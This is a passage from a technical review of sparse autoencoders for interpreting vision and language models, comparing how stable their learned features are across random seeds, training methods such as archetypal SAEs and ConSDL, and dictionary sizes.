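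The SAEs were compared on standard measures. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model, given a short description of a feature, predicts which texts activate it. Probing tests how well a single feature predicts a property of the text, such as its topic. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

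The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These are the best restricted results on each measure, however, and they do not all come from the same version. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma show the difference:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
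|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

SAEs with fully random atoms did almost as well on probing but much worse on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that probing is easy to pass because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given property by chance. The version that matched the trained SAE on causal editing had only partly random atoms. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a learned component of length 0.6, so an atom can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any useful direction, which is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions.

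In 30 comparisons with restricted versions, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and they did significantly better in 21 comparisons on probing and 20 on causal editing. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence for correct atoms. Korznikov and colleagues present the experiment as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs in general.

They checked a vision model only informally, comparing trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP by looking at the images that activated rarely used features. In two layers, some trained features were clearly more coherent, but many in the other two were ambiguous. They gave no scores, so the numerical results for language models may not carry over to images.

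Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the network instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. The two sets of SAEs had similar interpretability scores in many settings, especially for the larger models. As a control, they replaced each word's vector with fresh noise at each occurrence, and the scores fell to near chance.

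The control suggests that the input produced much of the interpretability. If the input to a layer is already a sparse sum zD, multiplying it by any fixed matrix W gives z(DW), which has the same codes but different atoms. A random network can therefore pass on sparse structure that it never learned. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence in small models that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. Photographs have sparse structure too, as the striped atoms learned from pixel patches show, so an untrained vision transformer might also yield features that people could name.

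Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented something more abstract. The average interpretability scores did not reflect this difference.

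## Retraining with a different random seed

The simplest way to test whether an SAE's features depend on chance is to retrain it with a different seed and compare the two dictionaries. Researchers can do this on any real model because they don't need to know the correct features in advance. Choi and colleagues' results on artificial data suggest that agreement between the dictionaries is some evidence that the features are correct.

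### The baseline in vision

Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared dictionary methods on DINOv2, SigLIP, another vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. They trained each dictionary four times on the same ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They then matched the atoms one to one between runs and averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. The table gives their results for DINOv2, using dictionaries of 2,000 atoms with about a tenth active on each token. Semi-NMF is a form of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) that allows negative numbers in the atoms, and convex NMF builds each atom as a weighted average of real activations.

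| Method | Mean matched cosine | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.54 | 90% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.71 | 84% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.93 | 67% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55% |

Changing 5% or 10% of the training data, instead of the seed, had a similar effect.

The older methods are more repeatable but explain much less of the activations. Their atoms also resemble one another more. The reported dictionary ranks imply that one shared direction accounts for about 19% of the squared length of the semi-NMF atoms, but less than 1% for the TopK SAE. Unrelated semi-NMF atoms would therefore tend to have a higher cosine than unrelated SAE atoms. This background similarity is far too small to produce a score of 0.93, but the gap between 0.54 and 0.93 probably exaggerates the difference in repeatability.

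### What a mean of 0.5 can mean

As a first approximation, Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 as meaning that half of the concepts remain after retraining and the other half are new and perpendicular to the old ones. A mean of 0.54 fits this reading, since it would result if 48% of the atoms came back exactly and the rest matched only by chance. But as with the averages on artificial data, the mean would also be 0.54 if every atom had turned by 57 degrees.

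The mean cosine between matched atoms does not show which features a researcher can keep. If the matches for fur, brown and contour have cosines of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.20, the mean is 0.71 and only contour is in doubt. If all three cosines are 0.71, the mean is the same, but retraining has recovered none of the atoms.

In the DINOv2 results, some atoms drifted more than others between runs. The best-matched pair of TopK atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.993, but the second most important feature for the rabbit class in one run had no match above 0.58 in another. These two examples don't show how many atoms match well and how many match poorly.

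Li provides better, though indirect, evidence from five ReLU SAEs trained with different seeds in each of three settings, two on DINOv2 and one on SigLIP. Li tried to predict whether removing either of two matched features would change the model's output in nearly the same way, which was true of between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. A rule requiring an atom cosine of at least 0.96 and similar encoder weights gave the wrong prediction for at most 3.4% of pairs, so the share of pairs that satisfied the rule must be within 3.4 points of the share with similar effects. This means that about two thirds or more of the sampled features came back within 16 degrees of their original direction in the best setting, and about one in eight did in the worst. Some features in vision models therefore survive retraining, but the share varies by setting and is not always about half.

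### Counting features one at a time

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of the mean by reporting the share of atoms whose match exceeds a threshold, usually a cosine of 0.7. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose did this for language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They matched the two SAEs once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights, and counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

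By this rule, two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 atoms, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The matched cosines formed two separate groups, one high and one low, so in this case the mean did hide a mixture of features that recurred across seeds and features that did not.

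A cosine of 0.7 is well above chance but still lenient, since it permits an angle of 46 degrees. By Li's formula, given earlier, two features with identical coefficients and an atom cosine of 0.7 differ by 60% of the feature's squared size. The cosine would have to reach 0.875 to reduce this difference to 25%. Matching at 0.7 is also not transitive, because atoms A and C can both match atom B and yet be perpendicular to each other. Counts from different papers are comparable only if they use the same rule and threshold.

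A comparison of two runs also can't distinguish a feature that always recurs from one that recurs half the time. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of features were missing from all eight other runs. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

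Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues give each feature its own number in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They choose one SAE as the anchor and train N others from different seeds. The reappearance probability of feature i is estimated by

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs containing an atom with a cosine of at least 0.7 to atom i) / N

The paper calls a feature stable if its estimated probability of reappearing in another run is at least 0.95, and unstable if that estimate is at most 0.05. The main experiment has N = 95, so the standard error is at most about 0.05. The DINOv2 comparison has four runs, which allow only three comparisons for each anchor. With so few, a feature with a true probability of one half has a one in eight chance of appearing in all three other runs and looking perfectly stable.

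### What the runs have in common

A seed can control the starting weights, the order of the training batches, and the sample of data. Brzozowski and Chung point out that papers on stability differ in which of these they vary. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, changed the starting weights but trained both SAEs on the same data in the same order. Fel, Lubana and colleagues varied the batch order, but their own archetypal method began every run from the same dictionary, so the agreement between its final dictionaries did not test whether runs converge from different starting points.

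Shared starting weights may also affect comparisons between layers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for language models, had started from the same seed. Other researchers had successfully matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that their success depended on the shared seed.

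Changing only the starting weights tests whether training reaches the same features each time, but not whether those features depend on the training images. An atom for French horns might recur in every run on ImageNet, which has a class for them, and never appear in an SAE trained on street scenes. Replacing 10% of the images is a mild test of this dependence.

Dead atoms can distort the comparison in either direction. They get no training signal from reconstruction and stay near their random starting directions, so they match nothing in a run with different starting weights. If a fifth of the atoms died in both runs and all the others recurred exactly, the mean score would be only about 0.82. If both runs started from the same weights, the dead atoms might match perfectly and raise the score.

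Duplicates cause a different problem. If one run has three copies of a fur atom and another has one, one-to-one matching leaves two copies without a good match, while nearest-neighbour matching counts all three as recurring. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) show the effect of spare atoms using artificial data with 80 true atoms. SAEs with 160 atoms recovered the true atoms with a mean cosine of 0.95, but two such SAEs agreed with each other at only 0.77. Several learned atoms fitted the same true atom about equally well, and the surplus ones counted only in the comparison between runs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the share of dead features and the rate of duplication along with stability across seeds.

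Neither problem explains the low score on DINOv2. In the TopK dictionaries of Fel, Lubana and colleagues, almost no atoms were dead, and no two atoms in the same dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.73.

### Whether TopK is less stable than ReLU

Studies of language models disagree about which type of SAE is more repeatable. Song and colleagues argue that consistency between runs is achievable and should be an essential standard. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs reached a mean matched cosine of 0.82, while their ReLU SAEs reached only 0.47. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 0.79 and 0.57. Paulo and Belrose found instead that ReLU SAEs trained with the sum penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Earlier work on ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 had reported that different seeds shared more than 90% of features, though with smaller dictionaries.

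Dead atoms may explain part of the conflict, a suggestion that Brzozowski and Chung repeat from a public discussion of Paulo and Belrose's paper. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs contained many atoms that were rarely or never active, which lowered the mean. The choice of settings also matters, because Song and colleagues tried several levels of sparsity for each type of SAE and reported the most consistent one. For Pythia, this was the strongest penalty they tried for ReLU and the smallest k they tried for TopK, so a wider search might have changed both figures.

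The comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 is more informative because they also report how well each SAE reconstructs. A ReLU SAE with 91 active atoms per token explained 85.6% of the variance, and a TopK SAE with 32 active atoms explained 86.2%. In the ReLU SAE, 76% of features were stable and 0.6% were unstable, compared with 62% and 5.3% in the TopK SAE. ReLU therefore looks more repeatable even when reconstruction quality is nearly equal, although it needed almost three times as many active atoms.

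The DINOv2 results show the same pattern, with 0.71 for ReLU and 0.54 for TopK and almost no dead atoms in either. However, the ReLU SAE explained less variance, so the vision comparison is less well controlled. ReLU SAEs seem more repeatable than TopK SAEs when few of their atoms are dead, and Song and colleagues' result is probably the exception. That would not make ReLU features more correct, since the sum penalty may only narrow the choice among solutions.

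TopK dictionaries agree less across seeds when they use more active atoms. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the share of unstable features rose from 5.3% to 11.8%, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia. It is therefore risky to conclude from the scores of 0.54 and 0.82 that vision models have less stable features than language models, because the DINOv2 dictionaries used about 200 active atoms out of 2,000, while the Pythia ones used 20 out of 16,384. By the compressed-sensing estimate, identifying 200 atoms out of 2,000 takes about 460 dimensions with a constant of 1 and 920 with a constant of 2. DINOv2 has 768, so even a perfect dictionary might not determine the codes.

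### Common features recur more often

A mean over atoms weights an atom active on half of all patches the same as one active on a handful, although their repeatability differs. In *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025), Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five SAEs on SigLIP embeddings, matching features by cosine similarity. According to Li's summary, they found that the most active features were stable.

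The language-model studies measured the same tendency. In the TopK SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on Pythia, features active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million had a mean matched cosine of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for features active on more than about 27,000 per million. These groups contain only 127 and 33 of the 16,384 features, respectively. The largest group, active on roughly 50 to 1,200 tokens per million, averaged 0.84.

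Rare features may recur less often because they give the SAE few examples to learn from and reduce the loss only slightly. In their artificial data, Song and colleagues also found that SAEs with too few atoms used a disproportionate share of them for the most common groups of true features. But frequency does not fully explain recurrence, since Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of features on Pythia that did not recur but were active more often than those that appeared in every run.

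For image content, the features that contribute most to reconstructing a typical patch may therefore be more repeatable than the dictionary as a whole. This is less reassuring for anyone who wants an SAE to find rare content, such as an unusual object or a defect in a scan.

### Unstable features in a language model

Gerasimov and colleagues give the most detailed account of which features recur, but it covers only language models. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 atoms, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens, presented in the same order in every run.

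The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features were near that value. Around half recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, about a tenth in at most 5%, and the rest were spread in between. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. Given the number of features in each group, this implies that about 38 of the 64 atoms active on a typical token were stable and about 3 were unstable. Unstable features also responded to simpler patterns. Automatically generated explanations mentioned a "substring", such as "Tro" at the start of a word, for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. They mentioned phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. From the explanations alone,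 GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

To measure how much the features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues removed some from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, which more than compensates for the difference in activity. Removing the unstable features still had much less effect on the variance explained and on GPT-2's next-word prediction. This alone does not show that unstable features are noise.

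The unstable atoms of one SAE fill roughly 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, while an equal number of stable atoms fill about 620. The dimensions that unstable atoms fill are largely the same in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions that best summarize the unstable atoms of one SAE summarize those of another almost equally well. A simple classifier they trained to identify unstable atoms in one run worked about as well in other runs.

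Retraining with a different seed tests for the ambiguity shown by the example of points on a circle. Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced that ambiguity with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true atoms pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane. The eighty reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs still recovered the plane itself better than chance. Rotation within a shared subspace is therefore enough to make features unstable.

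It is less clear that this produces most of the unstable features in GPT-2, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it does. A region of 450 out of 768 dimensions is so large that even a random subspace of that size would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction. Knowing that unstable atoms share such a region narrows down where the disagreement is, but it does not identify small groups of atoms that belong together, like the two atoms of one plane, and could be used as alternative units.

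Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply over a wide range of thresholds, even though many features still had explanations that scored well. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one where interpretability scores did not. They also pooled the features of several runs, built a new dictionary from the most repeatable ones and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but during that training some of its features drifted towards directions that recur less often. These less repeatable directions evidently help with reconstruction, which pure noise would not do.

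### How far this carries over to images

Some of this pattern also appears in vision models. The most active SigLIP features are stable, and Li's results imply a substantial group of nearly exact matches. The rest still needs evidence from vision models, because the DINOv2 and SigLIP comparisons described here used four or five runs each, too few to estimate well how likely a feature is to reappear. A direct test would be to train dozens of SAEs on one layer of DINOv2, sort the features by how often they recur, and compare the subspaces that the unstable ones span.

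There is reason to expect a different outcome in vision models. Many unstable features in GPT-2 respond to fragments of spelling, which have no obvious equivalent in a photograph. Images also have many continuous properties, and an SAE can divide their concept manifolds at arbitrary points. If these divisions cause most of the instability in vision, unstable features could be common and active on many patches, and removing them could have a much larger effect than in GPT-2.

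Li includes a more limited form of the subspace test for vision models. Besides finding a feature's single best match in the other SAE, Li builds replacements for it from several of that SAE's features, either by adding features one at a time, up to eight, or by fitting a weighted sum of all the SAE's features. Such a replacement can reproduce a feature like "brown fur" even if the other run has split it. A replacement made of two or three features would be good evidence of a split, while one that needed thousands of small weights would show only that the two dictionaries carry similar information.

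## Training methods that make dictionaries agree

Several groups have changed SAE training so that separate runs produce more similar dictionaries. Runs that all copied one fixed list of atoms would agree perfectly, whatever the vision model had learned, so it matters whether each method's agreement comes from the activations or from the method itself.

### Atoms built from real activations

Fel, Lubana and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE for vision models. An ordinary SAE can place an atom anywhere in activation space, including directions that no token comes near. On DINOv2, the atoms of their TopK SAE had an average cosine of only 0.45 with the closest real activation. They suspect that this freedom makes the dictionary depend on the seed. For given codes Z and tokens A, a training step moves the dictionary D in proportion to

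ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

The first term is a weighted sum of tokens and pulls the atoms towards the data. The second depends on the current dictionary, which depends in turn on where training began. This dependence does not fully explain why the seed matters, because for fixed codes the two terms cancel at the dictionary with the smallest error, and there is only one such dictionary unless some features are redundant. The seed must therefore affect the result through the codes, which change along with the dictionary.

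The archetypal SAE removes the freedom by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real tokens, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. Averaging over all 250 million tokens of ImageNet would be impractical, so the method works with a summary of them:

1. Run k-means on the activations and store the cluster centres as the rows of a table C, which stays fixed. Fel, Lubana and colleagues used 32,000 centres.
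2. Give each atom a row of weights, one per centre, and collect these rows in a table W. The dictionary is then D = WC.
3. Train the encoder and W to reduce the reconstruction error. At each step, set negative weights to zero and rescale each row so that it adds up to one.

Cluster centres are themselves averages, so they lie inside the cloud of tokens, and averages of them cannot reach its edges. A relaxed version therefore adds a small correction to each atom:

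D = WC + Λ

No row of Λ may be longer than a chosen limit δ.

The constraint excludes some atoms that an ordinary SAE could learn. Suppose that every furry token is also brown, as in (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0), where the first coordinate measures fur and the second brown. Every weighted average of these tokens contains both properties, so neither can be an atom alone. A strict archetypal SAE therefore favours combinations that occur in real tokens over properties that never occur alone. With δ = 1, the correction can subtract (0, 1, 0, 0) from the first token and leave pure fur.

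On DINOv2, the relaxed version had a mean matched cosine of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for the TopK SAE. It explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for TopK, and its atoms had an average cosine of 0.94 with the closest real activation. The method's atoms also came closer to the directions that image classifiers use for their classes, an advantage that does not depend on whether the runs agree. On ConvNeXt, with 32,000 atoms, the average alignment between a class direction and its best atom was 0.56, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

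Fel, Lubana and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between two archetypal dictionaries. But when both runs use the same data, any two dictionaries of averaged tokens satisfy the bound, so it gives no reason to expect both runs to arrive at the same dictionary.

### Runs that agree before training starts

Brzozowski and Chung object that the archetypal runs agreed before training began. In the published implementation, W starts with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Λ starts at zero, so each atom starts as the cluster centre with the same index. Every run uses the same centres, so the dictionaries start out identical. The runs differ only in the encoder's starting weights and the order of the batches, and these differences can only make the dictionaries less alike.

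The final agreement of such runs is therefore not evidence that they converged, because converging means starting apart and moving together. A score taken only at the end cannot show whether this happened, so Brzozowski and Chung recommend measuring the distance between runs throughout training.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start, they used a public example notebook from the archetypal SAE project, which trains on DINOv2 tokens from rabbit pictures. The distance is 1 minus the mean matched cosine, so lower values mean closer agreement.

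| Training | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random starts | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

Runs of an ordinary SAE with the shared start agreed far better than runs of the archetypal SAE. Their distance of 0.068 corresponds to a matched cosine of 0.93, which the archetypal SAE had reached on the whole of ImageNet. The archetypal runs began at a distance of zero and drifted to 0.243, so the constraint did not preserve their initial agreement in this test. It is unclear why they drifted further than the unconstrained runs. The order was the same on the language model Pythia-160M, with distances of 0.200, 0.170 and 0.112.

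Brzozowski and Chung also report a fourth condition, an archetypal SAE with its constraint switched off, which gives exactly the same figures as the ordinary SAE with the shared start. They point out that the two are the same model written in two ways, so the match does not confirm the result a second time.

The archetypal constraint slowed convergence between runs that started apart. Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and gave each run its own random weights W, which put the starting dictionaries about 0.88 apart. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen to 0.35, even though the runs shared the same cluster centres. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17 in the same number of tokens, and archetypal SAEs with the shared start stayed at zero throughout. These distances use each atom's nearest neighbour instead of one-to-one matching.

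There is less evidence for vision models. The DINOv2 test covers one image class and one set of hyperparameters, with 20 passes through the data, and includes no archetypal runs from different starts. Its SAEs explained at most 57% of the variance, whereas those trained on all of ImageNet explained 89%. The objection holds against the original argument, because a score of 0.93 from a shared start is not evidence of convergence, but it does not show that archetypal SAEs trained on ImageNet from different starts would fail to converge. Choi and colleagues had wanted to include the archetypal SAE in their comparison but left it out because they could not get sufficiently stable results in their settings.

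The shared start is probably still arbitrary to some extent, even though k-means computes the centres from the activations. K-means also begins from random choices, and with 32,000 centres, a new seed would probably produce a different set. Rerunning k-means with a new seed before training each SAE would test how far the data determine the centres. A fixed start can still be useful, for example to keep the labels of most features valid after retraining, but an ordinary SAE can have that benefit without the constraint.

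### The offset from the origin

Brzozowski and Chung also object to the cosine itself. It compares directions from the origin, so it can be high only because the whole cloud of points lies far from the origin. For example, two cluster centres at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

Real activations have such an offset. Centering reduced the average cosine between cluster centres almost to zero, from 0.298 on DINOv2 and 0.362 on Pythia-160M. An archetypal atom is an average of centres, so it includes the offset, but an ordinary SAE can store the mean in its offset b, so its atoms don't have to point in the mean's direction. Without centering, a comparison between the two therefore favours the archetypal SAE.

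The archetypal SAE paper reports standardizing its activations, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and then dividing by its standard deviation. This would have removed the offset. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying software library, but the code behind the ImageNet results may have been different.

The published figures suggest that the offset matters less than the shared starting point. As with semi-NMF, the reported rank of the archetypal dictionary on DINOv2 limits the background similarity of its atoms. The average cosine is at most about 0.17, which cannot produce a score of 0.93. The offset also doesn't affect the comparison of starting points, because Brzozowski and Chung centered the activations first.

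### Optimizing each code separately

Choi and colleagues instead penalize similar atoms, but only when they are active on the same token. Their encoder-free method, ConSDL, which recovered nearly all the atoms in their artificial data, adds this penalty to searching for each token's code and re-estimating its coefficients. For each active atom, the penalty depends on the most similar atom active on that token, and it applies only if their cosine similarity exceeds a set margin.

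They tested the method on the second-to-last layer of CLIP and DINOv2, and on two small language models. The dictionaries had 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 atoms, with about 32, 64 or 128 active per token. Each setting had three runs, and the seed controlled both the starting weights and the order of the data. Nothing made the dictionaries similar at the start, so agreement at the end indicates convergence. For each vision model, the table gives the mean cosine for atoms and the mean correlation for coefficients, averaged over the nine settings.

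| Method | CLIP atoms | CLIP coefficients | DINOv2 atoms | DINOv2 coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Averaged over all four models, ConSDL scored 0.84 for atoms and 0.78 for coefficients. MP-SAE came closest on atoms, with 0.82, but scored only 0.49 for coefficients, so its matched features often pointed in similar directions while being active on different tokens.

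Even ConSDL's features differ between training runs. Their atom cosine averages 0.84 and their coefficient agreement averages 0.78. By Li's formula, two equally strong features with these values differ by about 69% of the feature's squared size, though many individual features match much better. In dictionaries of 12,288 atoms trained on CLIP, with 128 active, about 9,000 ConSDL atoms had an average cosine above 0.7 with their matches in the other two runs, compared with about 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. Some of the additional atoms are narrower versions of features that the ReLU SAE also learned.

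Settings can matter as much as the method. On DINOv2, with 3,072 atoms and 32 active, ordinary TopK SAEs agreed as well as ConSDL did, at 0.90. The lower figure of 0.54 came from SAEs with much denser codes, among other differences, so it may not be typical of DINOv2. On CLIP, with 12,288 atoms and 32 active, MP-SAE had higher atom agreement than ConSDL, at 0.69 versus 0.64.

The comparison also slightly favours ConSDL and the ReLU SAE. For these two, Choi and colleagues tried several penalty strengths near each sparsity target and kept the one with the best combination of atom agreement and usable atoms, whereas they set the sparsity of the TopK methods directly. This probably does not explain all of ConSDL's advantage, since several other ConSDL settings on CLIP also beat the best rival.

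Training ConSDL on CLIP with 12,288 atoms takes about ten times as long per token as training a TopK SAE. ConSDL also explained up to five percentage points less of the variance on CLIP than TopK did at a similar sparsity.

Choi and colleagues also compared three ConSDL runs on CLIP using a single photograph of a handler with animals in front of a fence. For each run, they grouped the photograph's patches into ten regions according to their codes. The regions were nearly identical, with an agreement of 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1 between runs. Dictionaries with quite different atoms could still group the same patches together, so this is weaker evidence than it appears. One feature on an animal's head is more informative. In all three runs, it responded to animals in close physical contact, such as nuzzling or huddling, whatever their species. The matched atoms in the other two runs had cosines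 of only 0.75 and 0.79 with the first run's atom, so a feature can keep its apparent meaning when its direction changes considerably.

### Agreement from duplicate atoms

Removing the penalty on similar atoms raised the agreement between ConSDL dictionaries. On CLIP, with 12,288 atoms and about 128 active, Choi and colleagues measured a mean matched cosine of 0.85 without the penalty and 0.78 with it. But removing the penalty also increased the number of atoms that were near-copies of others in the same dictionary from about one to 5,564.

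Duplicates can raise the average cosine similarity between runs if both runs make extra copies of the features that recur most easily. Suppose a dictionary has ten distinct atoms, of which five match perfectly in another run and five have a cosine of 0.2. The mean is 0.6. If both runs add a second copy of each of the five reliable atoms, the mean rises to 0.73, although neither dictionary contains any new features.

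Similar atoms account for most or all of the difference in agreement on CLIP between dictionaries trained with and without the penalty. When Choi and colleagues merged atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.6, they removed 41% of the atoms in the dictionary trained without the penalty, and its agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The penalty therefore gave the dictionary many more distinct atoms at the same level of agreement.

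Re-estimating the coefficients had a smaller effect on CLIP than on the language model. With the penalty in place, re-estimation raised agreement from 0.70 to 0.78 on CLIP and from 0.30 to 0.81 on Pythia-160M, where thousands of atoms died without re-estimation.

ConSDL does not specify which directions the atoms should take, and its penalty on similar atoms lowers the agreement score. Since the runs also start from different dictionaries, most of the agreement must come from the activations. But every run models each token as a sparse sum of fixed directions with non-negative coefficients. If a vision model encodes some properties as curved manifolds, separate runs could converge on the same imperfect approximation of them.

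### Ordering, aligning and pooling

Other methods have so far produced results only on language models. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) puts the atoms in a fixed order. Matryoshka SAEs already use a few nested dictionaries to make the first atoms reconstruct a token reasonably well without the rest. The ordered SAE extends this requirement to however many of the first atoms are kept. If L(ℓ) is the reconstruction error with only the first ℓ atoms available, training minimizes a weighted average of L(ℓ) over all ℓ. The most useful atoms should then come first in every run.

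Wang and colleagues give a theorem that the ordered loss fixes the positions of the atoms when the dictionary is otherwise unique. Hungarian matching ignores positions, however, so fixing them cannot raise the matched cosine. Any gain has to come from the loss leading training to better atoms. Training did find better atoms on artificial data with 100 true atoms in 80 dimensions, where the mean cosine with the true atoms rose from 0.48 for an ordinary SAE to 0.81 with the ordered loss. Agreement between runs rose less, from 0.57 to 0.66.

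On the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms, the ordered SAEs agreed less across runs on average than Matryoshka SAEs. They agreed more over the first 1,024 atoms, but this advantage was gone by the first 2,048. The runs had different initial weights, so the data must have produced the agreement on the early atoms. Part of the advantage may come from better sorting, since features that contribute a lot to reconstruction tend to recur in ordinary SAEs too.

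*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes an alternative to the archetypal constraint, requiring the dot product of each atom with its own encoder weights to equal 1. If a token is exactly t times an atom, the encoder's dot product for that feature is then t, before any offset. The rule links the encoder and decoder but favours no particular direction, so it does not build agreement into the dictionary.

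The aligned and ordinary SAEs had about 65,000 atoms and were trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For both ReLU and TopK versions, the aligned SAEs agreed better across seeds than the ordinary ones. With TopK, the gap appeared early and lasted throughout training. This kind of evidence was missing for the archetypal SAE. However, agreement was measured by nearest-neighbour matching, which counts duplicates as recurring. A count of duplicates would show whether the improvement extends to distinct features.

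*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools the most repeatable features of several runs without changing how each SAE is trained. There is evidence for each selected feature, because runs with different starts found it. But the pooled dictionary is stable because its features were selected for repeatability, so its stability is not further evidence that they are correct. Comparing two pools built from separate sets of runs would provide an independent check. Pooling also tends to discard features that few runs find, which could include features for rare content that the vision model does represent.

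## Changing the dictionary size or the model

A feature that appears under every seed may still depend on the number of atoms in the dictionary. Suppose a model represents a coloured shape as the sum of one of three colours and one of three shapes, with all six directions perpendicular. An SAE with six atoms can learn the colours and shapes separately, so each token has two active atoms with coefficients of 1. An SAE with nine atoms can learn every combination, such as "blue square". As with "brown fur", sparsity favours the compounds, because each token then needs one coefficient of 1.41 instead of two that add up to 2. All seeds could agree perfectly at each size, even though the two dictionaries divide the same images differently. A comparison across sizes could miss this difference, because "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just above the usual threshold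 for a match.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to explain why larger SAEs may learn combinations. It defines canonical units as unique, complete (they leave out no feature of the model) and atomic (they can't be divided into smaller units). Its experiments, all on language models, compare SAEs of different sizes to test whether the features are complete and atomic.

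### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 atoms. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching. They call a feature novel if adding it lowers the error, which means it carries information that the smaller SAE lacks. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Such a feature can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

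Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut, counting a feature as novel if its atom had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom of the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest atoms in the smaller SAE had cosines of about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

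Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 atoms to 12,288 by adding novel features and then swapping groups of similar ones. Both kinds of step lowered the error on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The largest ones probably were too, since the error still fell from 1.21 to 1.14 when the dictionary grew from 49,152 to 98,304 atoms.

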